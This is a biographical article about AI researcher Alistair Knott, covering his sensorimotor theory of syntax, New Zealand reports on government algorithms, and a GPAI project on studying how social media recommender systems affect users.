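# Alistair Knott: from the cognitive science of language to AI governance

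## Who is Alistair Knott, and how did a language researcher come to work on AI policy?

Alistair (Ali) Knott is Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand. Knott spent most of a thirty-year career building computer models of human language, but since the mid-2010s has worked more and more on how AI affects society and how governments should regulate it. From 2021 Knott co-led a project on social media at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body set up in 2020 whose expert groups ran AI policy projects.

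Much of Knott's later work concerns three kinds of AI system. A recommender algorithm chooses and orders the items in a user's social media feed, learning from what that user does. A harmful content classifier labels posts so that a platform can remove them or show them less. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request.

### Education and posts

Knott studied philosophy and psychology at Oxford from 1986 to 1989, then earned an MSc (1991) and a PhD (1992–1996) in AI at the University of Edinburgh. From 1995 to 1998 Knott held a research post at Edinburgh's Human Communication Research Centre. Knott became a lecturer in computer science at the University of Otago, in Dunedin, in 1998, then senior lecturer in 2001, associate professor in 2012 and full professor in 2021, and moved to Wellington in 2022. These dates come from Knott's university page, *Ali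 Knott*. Some biographies, including TEDxAuckland's *Alistair Knott*, give 1999 as the starting year at Otago.

Knott studied language through nearly all of this. TEDxAuckland traces the interest to a multilingual school in Brussels, and credits Knott with work on some of the first systems to generate text on the Web. At Otago, Knott then developed a theory of how sentences relate to seeing and acting. From 2016 to 2023 Knott also worked under contract for Soul Machines, an Auckland company that makes animated digital people, and part of that work was on the company's ethics policy.

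### The turn to policy

The earliest dated sign of Knott's move into AI policy is AI and Society, a discussion group he founded at Otago in 2015 or 2016 with Colin Gavaghan, from the law faculty, and James Maclaurin, a philosopher. NZTech, an alliance of New Zealand technology associations, said in August 2017 that the group was founded the previous year, but Knott wrote that October that it had met for over two years.

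Soon after, in January 2017, the New Zealand Law Foundation gave Otago $400,000 for a three-year study of what AI meant for law and public policy, as Corner (2017) reported in *Computerworld New Zealand*. Gavaghan led the study, with Knott and Maclaurin as collaborators.

Employment was among the first worries Knott raised in public talks that year. It was the main theme of a Royal Society lecture in Wānaka in August, attended by nearly 200 people. Knott drew on a well-known 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated how likely computers were to take over each occupation and rated telemarketers, accountants and commercial pilots among the most exposed. According to NZTech, Knott also wanted universities to require computer science students to study ethics and social science, and to teach law and politics students about AI. The next month, Knott discussed the risk predictions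 of the Accident Compensation Corporation, the state accident insurer, on national radio.

### The 2017 exchange on superintelligence

In October 2017 the University of Otago published two opinion pieces on successive days. The first, by Michael Winikoff, then a professor of information science at Otago, responded to a newspaper article about superintelligence, meaning machines that far exceed human intelligence (Winikoff, 2017). The article had introduced Max Tegmark, a physicist, as an AI expert. Winikoff cited a survey in which researchers who publish in machine learning took a calmer view. They gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 45 years, and thought explosive progress after that was possible but improbable.

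Winikoff then argued that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible. Physics limits computation, and computing theory shows that some problems have no efficient solution, so intelligence may also have a ceiling, much as a skydiver stops accelerating at terminal velocity. Asteroid strikes deserve concern because asteroids have hit the earth before. Superintelligence has no such precedent, and Winikoff thought one could equally well worry about telepathic cats taking over the world. Meanwhile, alarm about superintelligence drew attention away from the existing effects of automation.

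Knott (2017) accepted that AI researchers are the people to ask about the speed of progress, but argued that a computer science degree offers little help in working out what AI will do to people. He thought lawyers, philosophers, political scientists and psychologists know more about regulation and about how people deal with machines, and that those whose lives AI is likely to change should also have a say. He did not see 45 years as a reason to wait. Driverless cars already raised questions that only law and regulation could answer, and it would take a long time to decide whether society wants a machine that can do everything a person can, and who would control it. He wanted universities to prepare for this by training people in both technology and public policy.

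Knott used the same asteroid comparison to argue the opposite position on superintelligence. Astronomers track asteroids, he argued, because a strike would do so much damage, even though one is unlikely. He added that if we don't know whether superintelligence is possible, we can't rule it out either. And even if intelligence has a limit, he saw no reason to think human beings are anywhere near it.

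That question is the strongest objection to Winikoff's case, since a ceiling far above human ability would allow everything that Tegmark and others feared. The asteroid comparison is weaker, because astronomers can estimate the odds of an impact, while Knott gave no way to estimate the odds of superintelligence. He also gave no way to distinguish it from other imaginable catastrophes, which was the point of the cat example. But the two differed little in practice. Both wanted researchers from many disciplines to work on existing AI straight away, and Knott agreed that nearer technologies should get most of the attention.

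### The Otago centre and its work on government algorithms

In April 2018, members of the Law Foundation project called for a public agency to oversee the predictive software that government departments use. On 2 May, the minister for government digital services, Clare Curran, announced a formal relationship with Otago's centre for law and emerging technologies. Within days, the university was forming a Centre for AI and Public Policy. The university's announcement, *Otago experts welcome invitation to work with Government on AI framework* (2018), named Gavaghan and Maclaurin as heads of the new centre and Knott as a founding member.

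The project's first report, *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, appeared in May 2019. Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues (2019) began with a problem of definition, because a law about AI has to say which systems it covers and there is no agreed definition of AI. They settled on "predictive models", which include both modern machine learning and statistical tools that departments had used for decades. One example was RoC*RoI, a risk tool that had been used in criminal justice for twenty years.

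Gavaghan and colleagues first called for independent overseers to check how well each model predicts and to publish the results, which the public could not then readily find. They were also wary of a popular safeguard, the rule that a person must take part in each automated decision. They warned that this rule could become a "regulatory placebo", and that adding a person can make a system less accurate. A companion paper from 2019, *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, explained that people who supervise a reliable machine tend to become complacent or rely on it too much, and stop noticing when it fails. Gavaghan and colleagues still saw a use for human involvement where a system is unreliable or a decision calls for discretion. But a right to human involvement means little unless people also have a right to know that a machine is deciding.

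Transparency was the more awkward subject, because the same group had recently questioned how much of it critics demanded from algorithms. According to its abstract on the philosophy index PhilPeople, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), by John Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan, argues that critics may hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overrate how transparent human decision-makers are. People, too, often cannot accurately explain their own decisions.

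The 2019 report nevertheless called for a good deal of openness. Part of this fits the paper well. New Zealand's Official Information Act already entitles people to reasons for official decisions, so requiring a tool to support meaningful explanations only holds it to the standard set for officials. The report also recommended that the public be able to inspect the algorithms, which is harder to reconcile with the paper because no one can inspect how an official reaches a judgement. The report's case for a regulator offers a partial answer. Someone who contests a single decision usually lacks the knowledge and means to challenge the tool behind it, and cannot see how that tool treats a whole population.

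For that reason, Gavaghan and colleagues wanted an independent agency in addition to individual legal rights. It would write guidelines, keep a register of the algorithms government uses, report on them to the public each year and monitor their effects. Knott argued more bluntly in the University of Otago's *AI rules and realities* that without such a body, people tended to hear about government AI through "scandalous headlines".

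The state chose a milder measure, the Algorithm Charter, which came out of its own 2018 stocktake. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI & Society seminars in 2024* (2024) describes the charter as a voluntary commitment to safe and transparent use. In April 2025 Peter Gluckman, a former chief science adviser to the prime minister, was still telling a Wellington audience that government use of large data sets needed independent oversight, according to the programme for Victoria University of Wellington's *AI and Society Seminars in 2025* (2025).

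### Jobs, a book, and who did what

In the second report, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs and Work in New Zealand*, Gavaghan, Knott and Maclaurin (2021) returned to the theme of the Wānaka lecture, but with less faith in forecasts. They were sceptical of any attempt to predict how many workers AI would displace, or which ones. They also doubted that mass unemployment would follow, reasoning that being out of work is so hard on people that most will take even insecure, low-value jobs instead.

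They worried more about where the profits would go. AI might make New Zealand workers more productive, replace them with systems owned in New Zealand, or replace them with systems owned by large foreign companies that are difficult to tax. To guard against the last possibility, they suggested that the country's sovereign wealth fund buy shares in such companies, and that the state consider backing local competitors, even in social media, as it had once set up Kiwibank to compete with foreign-owned banks. They also favoured a shorter working week. Bus drivers and nurses cannot do the same work in fewer hours, so the government would have to subsidise their employers.

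Other proposals for the workplace included hiring software with built-in checks for bias, impact assessments for algorithms in private firms, and a possible code of practice for surveillance of staff. According to the report, requiring chatbots to disclose that they are bots also merited serious consideration, at least for large purchases and political campaigns. APO, a policy library, counts 25 recommendations. The report came out in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT. Maclaurin revisited it in a 2023 Wellington seminar, whose abstract placed it in "a previous era".

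*A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, which MIT Press published in February 2021, covers the same concerns for general readers. It has seven authors, with Zerilli first and Knott fifth.

It is hard to tell how much of this work was Knott's. Gavaghan led the grant and ran the centre with Maclaurin. Zerilli, the project's postdoctoral fellow, is first author of both philosophical papers and the book. The two reports are jointly authored, with no chapters attributed to individuals. Knott was the computer scientist among the three principal investigators, and described the role modestly in the University of Otago's magazine, saying that technologists know little about law or economics, "but we do know one piece of the puzzle". It is safest to attribute the arguments to the group and to treat the recommendations as positions that Knott signed and defended in public.

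### From government departments to social media companies

The 2019 report also explains why Knott's next project was international. Gavaghan and colleagues started with government because a small country can readily change how its own departments behave. They thought regulating the systems that Google and Facebook run was, if anything, more urgent, but it would need slow international agreements. Since companies and governments build predictive models with much the same techniques, the researchers hoped that their work on departments would prepare them for follow-up projects, "perhaps international ones".

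The subject had become pressing in New Zealand by the time the report came out. In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. According to the University of Otago's list of media work, Knott spoke on radio within days about how well technology companies could remove such video and how hard they were trying. In May Knott co-wrote a response to the Christchurch Call, a commitment by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. The following year Knott joined GPAI's working group on responsible AI.

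### GPAI and the role of a project co-lead

GPAI brought governments and outside experts together to study AI policy. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists 29 members, including New Zealand, India, the United States and the EU. The experts served in four working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

Member governments could nominate experts, or experts could put themselves forward. GPAI's Executive Council appointed them for three years, and GPAI expected about six to eight hours of voluntary work a month. Otago's page describes Knott as one of New Zealand's representatives, but according to IndiaAI's account of the rules, experts took part as individuals and did not represent any country or organisation. GPAI's terms of reference let working groups make practical recommendations and required every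 publication to state whose views it gave. A proposal from Knott's project therefore did not commit any government, including New Zealand's, and could take effect only if legislators or companies chose to adopt it.

At the end of 2020 the responsible AI group set up five committees, including one on the governance and transparency of social media. After discussions with GPAI's governing bodies, the group prioritised two projects for 2021: a strategy on climate and biodiversity, and Responsible AI for Social Media Governance. According to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2025), the social media project aimed to find safe ways for governments to study how recommender systems affect their users. The project built on the Christchurch Call and took New Zealand as its first case.

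Knott led the project throughout with Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa. The third co-lead was at first Kate Hannah, a New Zealand researcher on disinformation, and later Susan Leavy of University College Dublin. Co-leads steered a project's committee, and Knott also did much of the writing for this one, as first author of its 2021, 2022 and 2023 reports. The role also involved work outside GPAI. In the abstract for the University of Auckland's *Machine Learning Seminar by Prof. Ali Knott*, Knott mentions advocacy with EU and US policymakers and pilot studies in India. By then the work covered harmful content classifiers and the detection of AI-generated material as well as recommender algorithms.

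In 2024 GPAI joined forces with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose work on AI had until then been separate. GPAI (2024) asked its Ministerial Council to respond to the plan by 28 June, and treated no response as consent. Experts' projects now run through support centres as "GPAI Associated Projects". According to *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, these projects inform the policy discussions of member governments, so the experts still advise governments, which make the decisions.

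*Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) was written by Knott and five others for GPAI's project on the Safety and Assurance of Generative AI, part of the 2024 work plan. Inma Martinez led the work. The report is dated June 2025, but the experts had planned it before the merger, so neither GPAI's nor the OECD's members approved it. It compares how governments and developers test generative models, and calls for clearer labelling of AI-generated content, a subject close to Knott's own project. The foreword mentions forecasts by some AI researchers of a "point of no return" around 2027–2028 if developers do not change how they train models. In 2017 Knott and Winikoff had both worked from a survey that put even human-level AI decades away.

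### Wellington since 2022

Knott directs Victoria University of Wellington's AI and Society Research Group, which keeps the name of the Otago discussion group and works closely with the Otago centre. The group lists sixteen members from fields that include psychology, management and information science, among them Winikoff, who has also moved to Wellington. In 2023 Knott and Maclaurin joined a panel on AI and health that the Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor organised with the Ministry of Health.

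Knott organises the group's most regular public activity, a seminar series open to anyone and aimed at people with no technical background. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI and Society Seminar Series* lists between 22 and 24 talks for each year from 2023 to 2026, and Knott is now putting together the 2027 programme.

Knott's own talks there give a fair picture of recent views. In May 2024, Knott discussed the dispute between companies that release their generative models openly and those that keep them closed, and argued that some of the dilemmas shrink if parts of large AI systems are publicly owned and run. In February 2025, Knott reported back from the AI Action Summit in Paris, and a week later presented the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review prepared for the summit. Knott wrote that the leaders' communiqué had "basically ignored" the review, and many people saw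 this as the summit's main failing. Later talks that year covered AI in political conflict, the New Zealand government's new AI strategy and, with Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato, the Royal Society Te Apārangi's guidelines on using generative AI in research.

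## What did Knott propose about how language relates to seeing and acting?

Knott's main scientific proposal is that the grammar of a simple sentence follows the order in which a person looks and moves while experiencing the event the sentence describes.

### Early work on text and conversation

Knott's doctoral research at Edinburgh was about coherence relations, which are the links, such as cause or contrast, that turn a series of sentences into a text. Linguists disagreed about how many there are. In papers with Robert Dale from the 1990s, Knott argued that the list should be based on evidence from language, such as the use of connectives like "because" and "whereas". The question also mattered in practice, because a program that writes text has to decide how each sentence should relate to the one before it.

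One such program was ILEX, the Intelligent Labelling Explorer, which Knott developed with Michael O'Donnell, Chris Mellish and Jon Oberlander. It generated web pages about museum objects from a database. At Otago, Knott moved on to dialogue. In *Research Interests*, he describes a system he built with students and colleagues to teach parts of conversational Māori. According to his *Publications, Papers and Talks*, the group also analysed students' mistakes in an introductory university course and published a case study on teaching pronouns in 2009.

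### From meaning to grammar

By 2001 Knott was also working on how people manage to talk about what they see and do. An early University of Otago project page, *Language and Sensorimotor Cognition*, gives the starting hypothesis that a sentence's meaning describes a process in someone who is perceiving or acting, and describes the world only indirectly. The first examples were "There is a cat in the garden" and "John grabbed a cup".

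In 2003 the linguist James Hurford suggested that the logical structure of meaning, in which a predicate applies to one or more things, mirrors how the brain handles perception and movement. In *Do sensorimotor processes have reflexes in sentence syntax*, Knott supported this view and asked whether it extended to syntax, the way words and phrases combine into sentences.

Knott proposed that the syntactic structure of a sentence about a concrete event describes the sensorimotor routine through which someone experienced the event. A sensorimotor routine is a short sequence of acts of attention and movement, such as looking at a cup and grasping it. Knott gave the full account in *Sensorimotor Cognition and Natural Language Syntax* (MIT Press, 2012). *Syntactic Structures as Descriptions of Sensorimotor Processes* (2014) sets out the main ideas more briefly.

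If Knott's hypothesis is right, it offers a new explanation for Noam Chomsky's long-held view that all languages share an underlying structure. Chomsky argues that children are born with some knowledge of this structure. But Beran (2015) pointed out in *Language and Sensory-Motor Experience*, for Radio New Zealand, that neuroscientists have found no area of the brain that serves language alone. This makes an inborn knowledge of grammar harder to accept. Knott's hypothesis puts most of the shared structure outside language. People presumably watch someone grab a cup in much the same way, whatever language they speak.

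### The two theories behind the hypothesis

Knott took his account of syntax from Minimalism, a theory Chomsky developed in the 1990s. In Minimalism, a sentence has two levels of structure, phonetic form and logical form. Phonetic form includes the order in which a speaker says the words, and varies a great deal between languages. Logical form is the structure that the language system passes to the systems that deal with meaning, and Minimalists take it to be the same, or nearly the same, in every language.

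Logical form consists of phrases that all have the same shape. Each has a head, which determines the type of phrase, and two other positions, the specifier and the complement. The complement can hold another phrase, so phrases can nest. In the version Knott used, "The man grabs a cup" has three main phrases. The outermost concerns agreement with the subject, the next concerns agreement with the object, and the innermost is the verb phrase.

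Oddly, "man" and "cup" each appear twice in this structure, and "grabs" appears three times. According to the theory, the subject and object start inside the verb phrase, where they receive their roles as the one who acts and the thing acted on. They then move up to the agreement phrases to receive grammatical case, and the verb moves up to check its agreement with them. Each word leaves a copy behind when it moves, and speakers pronounce only one copy of each word. English speakers pronounce the upper copy of the subject and the lower copy of the verb, while Māori speakers pronounce a higher copy of the verb, so it comes first. Minimalists justify these movements by the range of facts about language that the movements explain, but do not suggest what they might correspond to in the brain.

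The other theory came from Dana Ballard and colleagues, who study how people use their eyes and hands. People move their eyes about three times a second, and each movement briefly gives the brain new information about what they are looking at. In 1997 Ballard's group proposed that, on this timescale, much of thinking consists of "deictic routines", which are the sensorimotor routines of Knott's hypothesis. At each step a person starts in some context, performs an act of attention or movement, receives a sensory signal as a result, and ends up in a new context for the next act.

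Later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, the brain's command to grab does not specify a target. The person first selects the target by attending to it, which sets details such as where to reach and how to shape the hand.

Knott linked the two theories by proposing that each phrase in logical form describes one step of the routine. The phrase as a whole stands for the starting context, its head for the act, its specifier for the sensory signal, and its complement for the new context. Since the new context is also the starting context for the next step, nested phrases describe a series of steps.

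### A man grabs a cup

Knott tested the match on a single event, a man reaching for and grasping an object, because neuroscientists have studied this kind of action in particular detail. The observer may be someone watching the man or the man himself, since people also experience their own actions.

The observer first attends to the man. Knott based this step on research into the mirror system, brain areas that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Activity in these areas does not show who is acting. Knott therefore argued that the brain must first enter a mode for either acting or watching, and that it does so by attending to the agent.

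The observer then attends to the cup. People reaching for an object usually look at it early in the reach. People watching someone else reach also tend to look at the target well before the hand gets there, and a 2010 eye-movement study by Webb, Knott and MacAskill is part of the evidence for this.

Only then does the observer's brain settle on the action of grabbing and follow it through. During this step the observer perceives the man a second time, now as a moving body. When the hand closes on the cup, the cup also registers a second time, through touch.

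| Step | Act | What the observer perceives | Matching phrase | Where the nouns appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attend to the man | The man, as an object in view | Subject agreement phrase | "man" as specifier |
| 2 | Attend to the cup | The cup, by sight | Object agreement phrase | "cup" as specifier |
| 3 | Grab, or follow the grab | The man, as a moving body, then the cup, by touch | Verb phrase | "man" as specifier, "cup" as complement |

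The two copies of each noun thus correspond to two experiences of the same person or object. Knott suggested that what linguists call the movement of a noun phrase reflects the circuits by which the brain learns that the man it first saw is the man now moving, and that the cup it saw is the cup it now feels. The rule that nouns must move up to receive case would reflect an observer's need to find the participants before following what they do.

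The three copies of the verb need a different explanation, which Knott based on how memory works. The psychologist Alan Baddeley had argued that the brain needs a temporary store for events. Signals must occur within about a tenth of a second of each other for the hippocampus to link them into a lasting memory, but even a simple event can last several seconds, so the brain must hold the event and replay it quickly. Knott added that the brain holds the event as a planned sensorimotor routine, and that speakers replay this plan when they produce a sentence.

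Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, many of them from monkeys, indicate that the neurons for every planned step stay active while a sequence runs. "Grab" would then be available at all three steps of the replay, which would explain why a language can place the verb at any of them. This continued activity would also explain why the "-s" on "grabs" carries information about the man even though it is attached to the verb, since the plan for attending to the man is active at the same time as the plan for grabbing.

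Knott regarded the match as evidence because linguists and neuroscientists had arrived at their accounts separately, from different kinds of data. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker the more freedom Knott had in choosing what to compare. He used an early, simplified version of logical form. Later versions contain more phrases, including one for tense, and his account predicts a further step in experience for each. Knott suggested that the tense phrase might correspond to the brain's switch between recalling an event and perceiving one, but described this as work in progress. In the example itself, the difference between "I grab" and "he grabs" matches the difference between acting and watching well, but the case for grammatical gender is more speculative.

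### A network that learns to produce sentences

Martin Takac, Lubica Benuskova and Knott built a neural network to test whether a system could learn a language from meanings in this form. They published the work in *Cognition* in 2012. Their 2011 preprint, *Mapping sensorimotor sequences to word sequences*, describes the tests in detail.

The network's input was an event, replayed as a routine. For the man and the cup, the replay gave the network seven opportunities to produce a word, with the meanings in the order man, grab, cup, grab, man, grab, cup. One part of the network learned which word went with which meaning. Another part, the control network, learned when to pronounce a word and when to stay silent. Its only input was the current position in the replay, so it had no information about the words.

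During training, the network received an event with a sentence describing it. At each opportunity to output a word, it compared the word it predicted with the next word of the sentence. If they matched, the control network learned to output the word at that point, and training moved on to the next word. If not, it learned to output nothing. For English word order, it learned to output words at the first three opportunities, giving "man grabs cup". For a language like Māori, which puts the verb first, it learned to output them at the second, fifth and seventh, giving "grabs man cup".

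Two more components dealt with set phrases, which are a known difficulty for Minimalism. One learned which words tend to follow each other, so that the network could express a single meaning as a phrase such as "Winnie the Pooh", or as a phrase with a gap in it, such as "kiss" someone "good bye". The other stopped the network from producing a word when its confidence in the next word was too low.

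The researchers trained ten copies of the network on an artificial language with 105 words, most of them common in toddlers' speech. Its grammar allowed 127,088 sentences. They trained each copy on 4,000 of these, about 3 per cent, then tested it on the meanings of 4,000 others. At their best, the copies produced a completely correct sentence for 98.3 per cent of the new meanings on average, against 99.4 per cent for those in the training set. The score was 93.5 per cent for sentences containing a phrase with a gap. In separate runs, the network learned all six possible orders of subject, verb and object.

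Takac and colleagues also compared the network's progress with that of children. The network began with single words and short combinations, and one copy of it went through a stage of regularly producing "I draw" and "we help" but never "we draw" or "I help". Small children also tend to tie their first word combinations to particular words. Full sentences appeared suddenly, after the fifteenth of thirty rounds of training. That jump is weak evidence about children, because the researchers had kept the control network switched off until then, assuming that the ability to replay events matures late.

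The high scores show that a routine of this kind contains enough information for a simple system to learn word order and apply it to new sentences. They do not show that the brain stores events in this way, since the researchers supplied the routine ready-made. The network also received no visual input. In a technical appendix, *A connectionist model of language acquisition and sentence generation*, Takac, Benuskova and Knott (2011) explain that they used a single unit to represent each type of object and each action.

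### The Marsden project

The Marsden Fund, which pays for basic research in New Zealand, supported the next stage with a three-year grant. In *Does Language Mirror the Structure of Sensorimotor Cognition?*, Knott and Benuskova planned to test the hypothesis on four types of sentence. For each type, they would use experimental evidence to model how people perceive the event described, then compare that model with the routine that the syntax predicted. They also planned to train the sentence generator on English, Māori and Slovak. Benuskova hoped the models might help researchers understand language disorders such as aphasia, according to the University of Otago's *Talking sense*.

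The results were published as separate models. *A neural network model of working memory for episodes* (Takac and Knott, 2013) showed how a network could store events as prepared routines. Other work dealt with the difference between singular and plural, and with sentences that say something has a property. In 2015 Takac and Knott presented the sentence generator's results for all three languages at a linguistics conference in Dunedin.

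The clearest test of a prediction concerned verbs such as "open", which can be used with or without an agent, as in "John opened the door" and "The door opened". Many linguists analyse the first sentence as having two verb phrases, roughly "John caused the door to open". If they are right, Knott's hypothesis predicts that performing the action has two stages. Jeremy Lee-Hand and Knott built a network that learned actions from their effects, and it first activated a command to cause something, then monitored the result. Knott thought this fitted the linguistic analysis very well. But he and Lee-Hand designed the network with that analysis in mind, so the match is weaker evidence than an experiment on people would be.

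The same model kept attention to the object separate from the command to cause something, but some linguists had proposed merging the two phrases that would describe these steps. Knott wrote that such a mismatch might mean the hypothesis was wrong, or might prompt linguists to look for evidence that the phrases are separate after all. Research between two fields often proceeds this way, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because researchers can revise either the model or the linguistic analysis.

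In the 2015 interview with Beran, Knott still called the proposal "a very optimistic idea" and stressed that the computer "baby" was very simple. The project had produced working models for parts of the hypothesis, but had not shown whether people's brains work the same way.

### Objections and Knott's answers

Reviewers received the book warmly. The linguist Viviane Deprez called it "a major advance", in a comment quoted on Knott and Benuskova's project page. The New Books Network's interview page, *Alistair Knott, "Sensorimotor Cognition and Natural Language Syntax"* (2014), says that big claims about language and the brain often imply that traditional linguistics is obsolete. Knott claimed instead that Minimalism is more relevant than even its defenders had thought. He raised most of the difficulties himself, in the 2014 article.

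Many linguists reject Minimalism. Critics such as Ray Jackendoff argue that it cannot properly handle phrases like "take someone to task", which mix fixed words with ordinary grammar. Minimalists also build a sentence from the bottom up, starting with the verb phrase, while speakers plan and produce it roughly from beginning to end. Knott accepted both criticisms. He kept logical form but gave up the procedure that generates it, since he could find nothing in the brain that assembles an event in reverse. He replaced that procedure with the replay of a routine, together with a network that learns set phrases from experience.

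This answers much of the criticism and makes the theory more attractive to linguists who think that children learn grammar mainly from what they hear. But the theory still depends on Minimalism, which Knott chose because, in his view, no other current account of syntax has a level of structure common to all languages. Without such a level, the hypothesis in its present form would have nothing to match with the routine.

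Differences between languages put that common level in doubt. English speakers say "John swam across the river", but French speakers say the equivalent of "John crossed the river swimming", and the two sentences differ in logical form. Māori speakers often use a passive where English speakers would use an active sentence. Knott replied that people can experience the same event through more than one routine, and that each language has conventions about which routine to express. This is plausible, but it weakens the original claim. Without independent evidence that the alternative routines exist, researchers could explain any difference between languages by supposing another routine.

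Abstract sentences are a bigger problem. "The company acquired a subsidiary" has the same logical form as the sentence about the cup, but the event it describes doesn't involve looking at a company and then reaching for a subsidiary. People may understand such sentences through metaphor, treating the company as an agent and the subsidiary as an object it takes. Knott considered this idea but thought it too early to work out the details while the concrete cases remained poorly understood.

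Verbs such as "like", "own" and "frighten" take a subject and an object without describing an action of one on the other. Knott proposed that subject and object reflect the order in which people attend to things, whatever the relation between them. "Frighten" seems to reverse that order, so he relied on linguists who argue that its object stands above its subject in logical form. He admitted that this complicated the account of logical form.

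The experimental evidence for the hypothesis as a whole is also thin. Most of the experiments Knott cited were about eye movements, grasping or memory, and other researchers had run them for other reasons. They support individual steps of the routine but did not test whether the routine shapes grammar. Knott argued that it makes sense to begin with perception and movement, because neuroscientists understand them best, and extend the account later. Others have taken up the idea. Reinboth's (2020) master's thesis at the University of Vienna, for example, started from Knott's proposal about the default order of these processes.

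### Soul Machines

The contract with Soul Machines let Knott continue this research in a commercial setting. The company's co-founder, Mark Sagar, had developed BabyX, an animated simulation of an infant. Takac, Knott's partner on the sentence generator, also worked on the project.

Several of their joint papers return to earlier themes. In 2020 Takac, Knott and Sagar described a system that learned movements from their perceptual effects, which the earlier work on "open" had also studied. In 2021 Sagar, Knott, Takac and eight others presented a platform for modelling how infants think, and used it to model how infants perceive events. Knott and Takac also published an article that year on the role of event representations in experience, memory and language.

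Besides working on the company's ethics policy, Knott wrote a paper with Sagar and Takac on the ethics of such simulations. *The ethics of interaction with neurorobotic agents*, published in *AI and Ethics* in 2021, uses BabyX as a case study of the ethical questions that arise when people interact with a simulated human. All three had helped to develop BabyX, which gave them inside knowledge of the system but also meant that they were assessing their own work.

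## How did Knott's GPAI project try to find out what recommender algorithms do to users?

Knott and his GPAI colleagues wanted outside researchers to use social media companies' own experiments to find out whether recommender algorithms lead people towards harmful content. They first sought the companies' voluntary cooperation, then turned to EU law. By September 2026 neither approach had led to the study they wanted.

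### How a feed could drift

Platforms usually build a feed in two stages, as Knott, Hannah and colleagues explained in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (2021). One algorithm shortlists items that similar users have engaged with. A second ranks those items, based largely on how likely the user is to click on, share or spend time on each one. Companies regularly retrain these systems on records of what users did.

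This creates a feedback loop, because users mostly choose from what the algorithm has already shown them. Suppose someone is slightly more likely to click on angry political posts than on others. The algorithm learns to show more of them, the user clicks on more of them as a result, and the next round of training strengthens the pattern. Knott and colleagues compared this to driving with a slightly misaligned steering wheel, where a tiny pull takes the car off the road if it continues.

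A 2019 mathematical model from Google DeepMind had shown that such drift is possible in principle. Other research had found small biases that could lead to it, since people are more inclined to share political messages that express moral emotion, mention political opponents or contain falsehoods. But companies try to correct their algorithms by mixing in items whose appeal to the user is still unknown. Knott and colleagues acknowledged these corrections, and also that a feed full of football or music does no harm. They presented the loop as a reason to investigate real platforms.

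### Why outside studies could not settle the question

Researchers outside the companies had already tried to find out, with conflicting results. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2022), Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues argued that the conflict was partly due to the methods used. One study found that political polarisation in the United States had grown most among people over 65, who used social media less than younger people. That suggests social media was not the main cause, but older people also tend to be more trusting of what they read online, which complicates the comparison.

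Two studies of YouTube had different weaknesses. The first found that recommendations tended to lead away from extreme political channels, but it used data for an anonymous viewer with no history, so it left out personalisation. The second used automated accounts that followed recommendations, and some reached far-right channels. This shows where recommendations can lead, but real people may not follow them.

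A/B tests avoid most of these problems. A company divides users at random into groups, gives each group a different version of the algorithm and compares the users' behaviour. Other influences, including extremists who recruit on the platform, should affect all the groups about equally, so the company can attribute a clear difference to the algorithm.

Here is an invented example. A company gives 100,000 users its current algorithm and another 100,000 a new version. Over a month, 2.0 per cent of the first group and 2.3 per cent of the second see extremist content, which is 2,000 people against 2,300. To judge whether the gap of 0.3 percentage points could be an accident, the company calculates its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance if it repeated the test:

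√(0.02 × 0.98 / 100,000 + 0.023 × 0.977 / 100,000) ≈ 0.00065, or 0.065 percentage points.

The gap is more than four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 1,000 users in each group, the standard error would be about 0.65 points, and the company could conclude nothing from the same gap. Small effects matter on a large platform, because 0.3 points of 100 million users is 300,000 people.

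Twitter had already published a study of this kind. When it introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it kept over 11 million users on a chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues later compared them with over 46 million users who had the personalised feed, and found that the personalised group was often more than twice as likely to see political posts. The algorithm boosted right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in every country studied except Germany.

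This was strong evidence that the algorithm changed what people saw, but weaker evidence that it moved them towards extreme content, because the algorithm generally boosted far-left and far-right politicians less than moderate ones. Knott and colleagues replied that if only a small minority of users moved towards extreme content, they would barely affect the average. That is true, but finding out whether such a minority exists would take a further study.

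### What the project asked companies to do

In 2021 Knott and colleagues wanted a company to add measures of extremism to tests it was already running. They called this a "fact-finding exercise" and did not ask for any change to users' feeds. They chose terrorist and violent extremist content because governments and companies were already working together on it under the Christchurch Call. New Zealand would be the first case, but any government could repeat the exercise for its own population.

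Deciding what to measure was harder. A company could count searches for terrorist material or views of it, but platforms remove this material when they find it, and few people look for it, so a test might miss a real effect. Many more people engage with milder content, such as hateful posts that platforms demote but do not remove, though most of them may never move on to anything more extreme. One way around the problem of removal was to examine records of past tests, which would include views of terrorist material that the platform had identified only later.

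By 2022 the plan also included safeguards against selective reporting. Outside researchers would work inside the company to check that it ran the study as agreed. They and the company would register the method in advance and publish the results as an ordinary scientific paper.

### From New Zealand to Twitter

The New Zealand government first approached one social media company, and Knott's group had a positive meeting with the company's engineers in 2021. In 2022, the group also pursued the idea through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies founded to share information about terrorist content. Knott joined one of the forum's working groups, which proposed three pilot studies.

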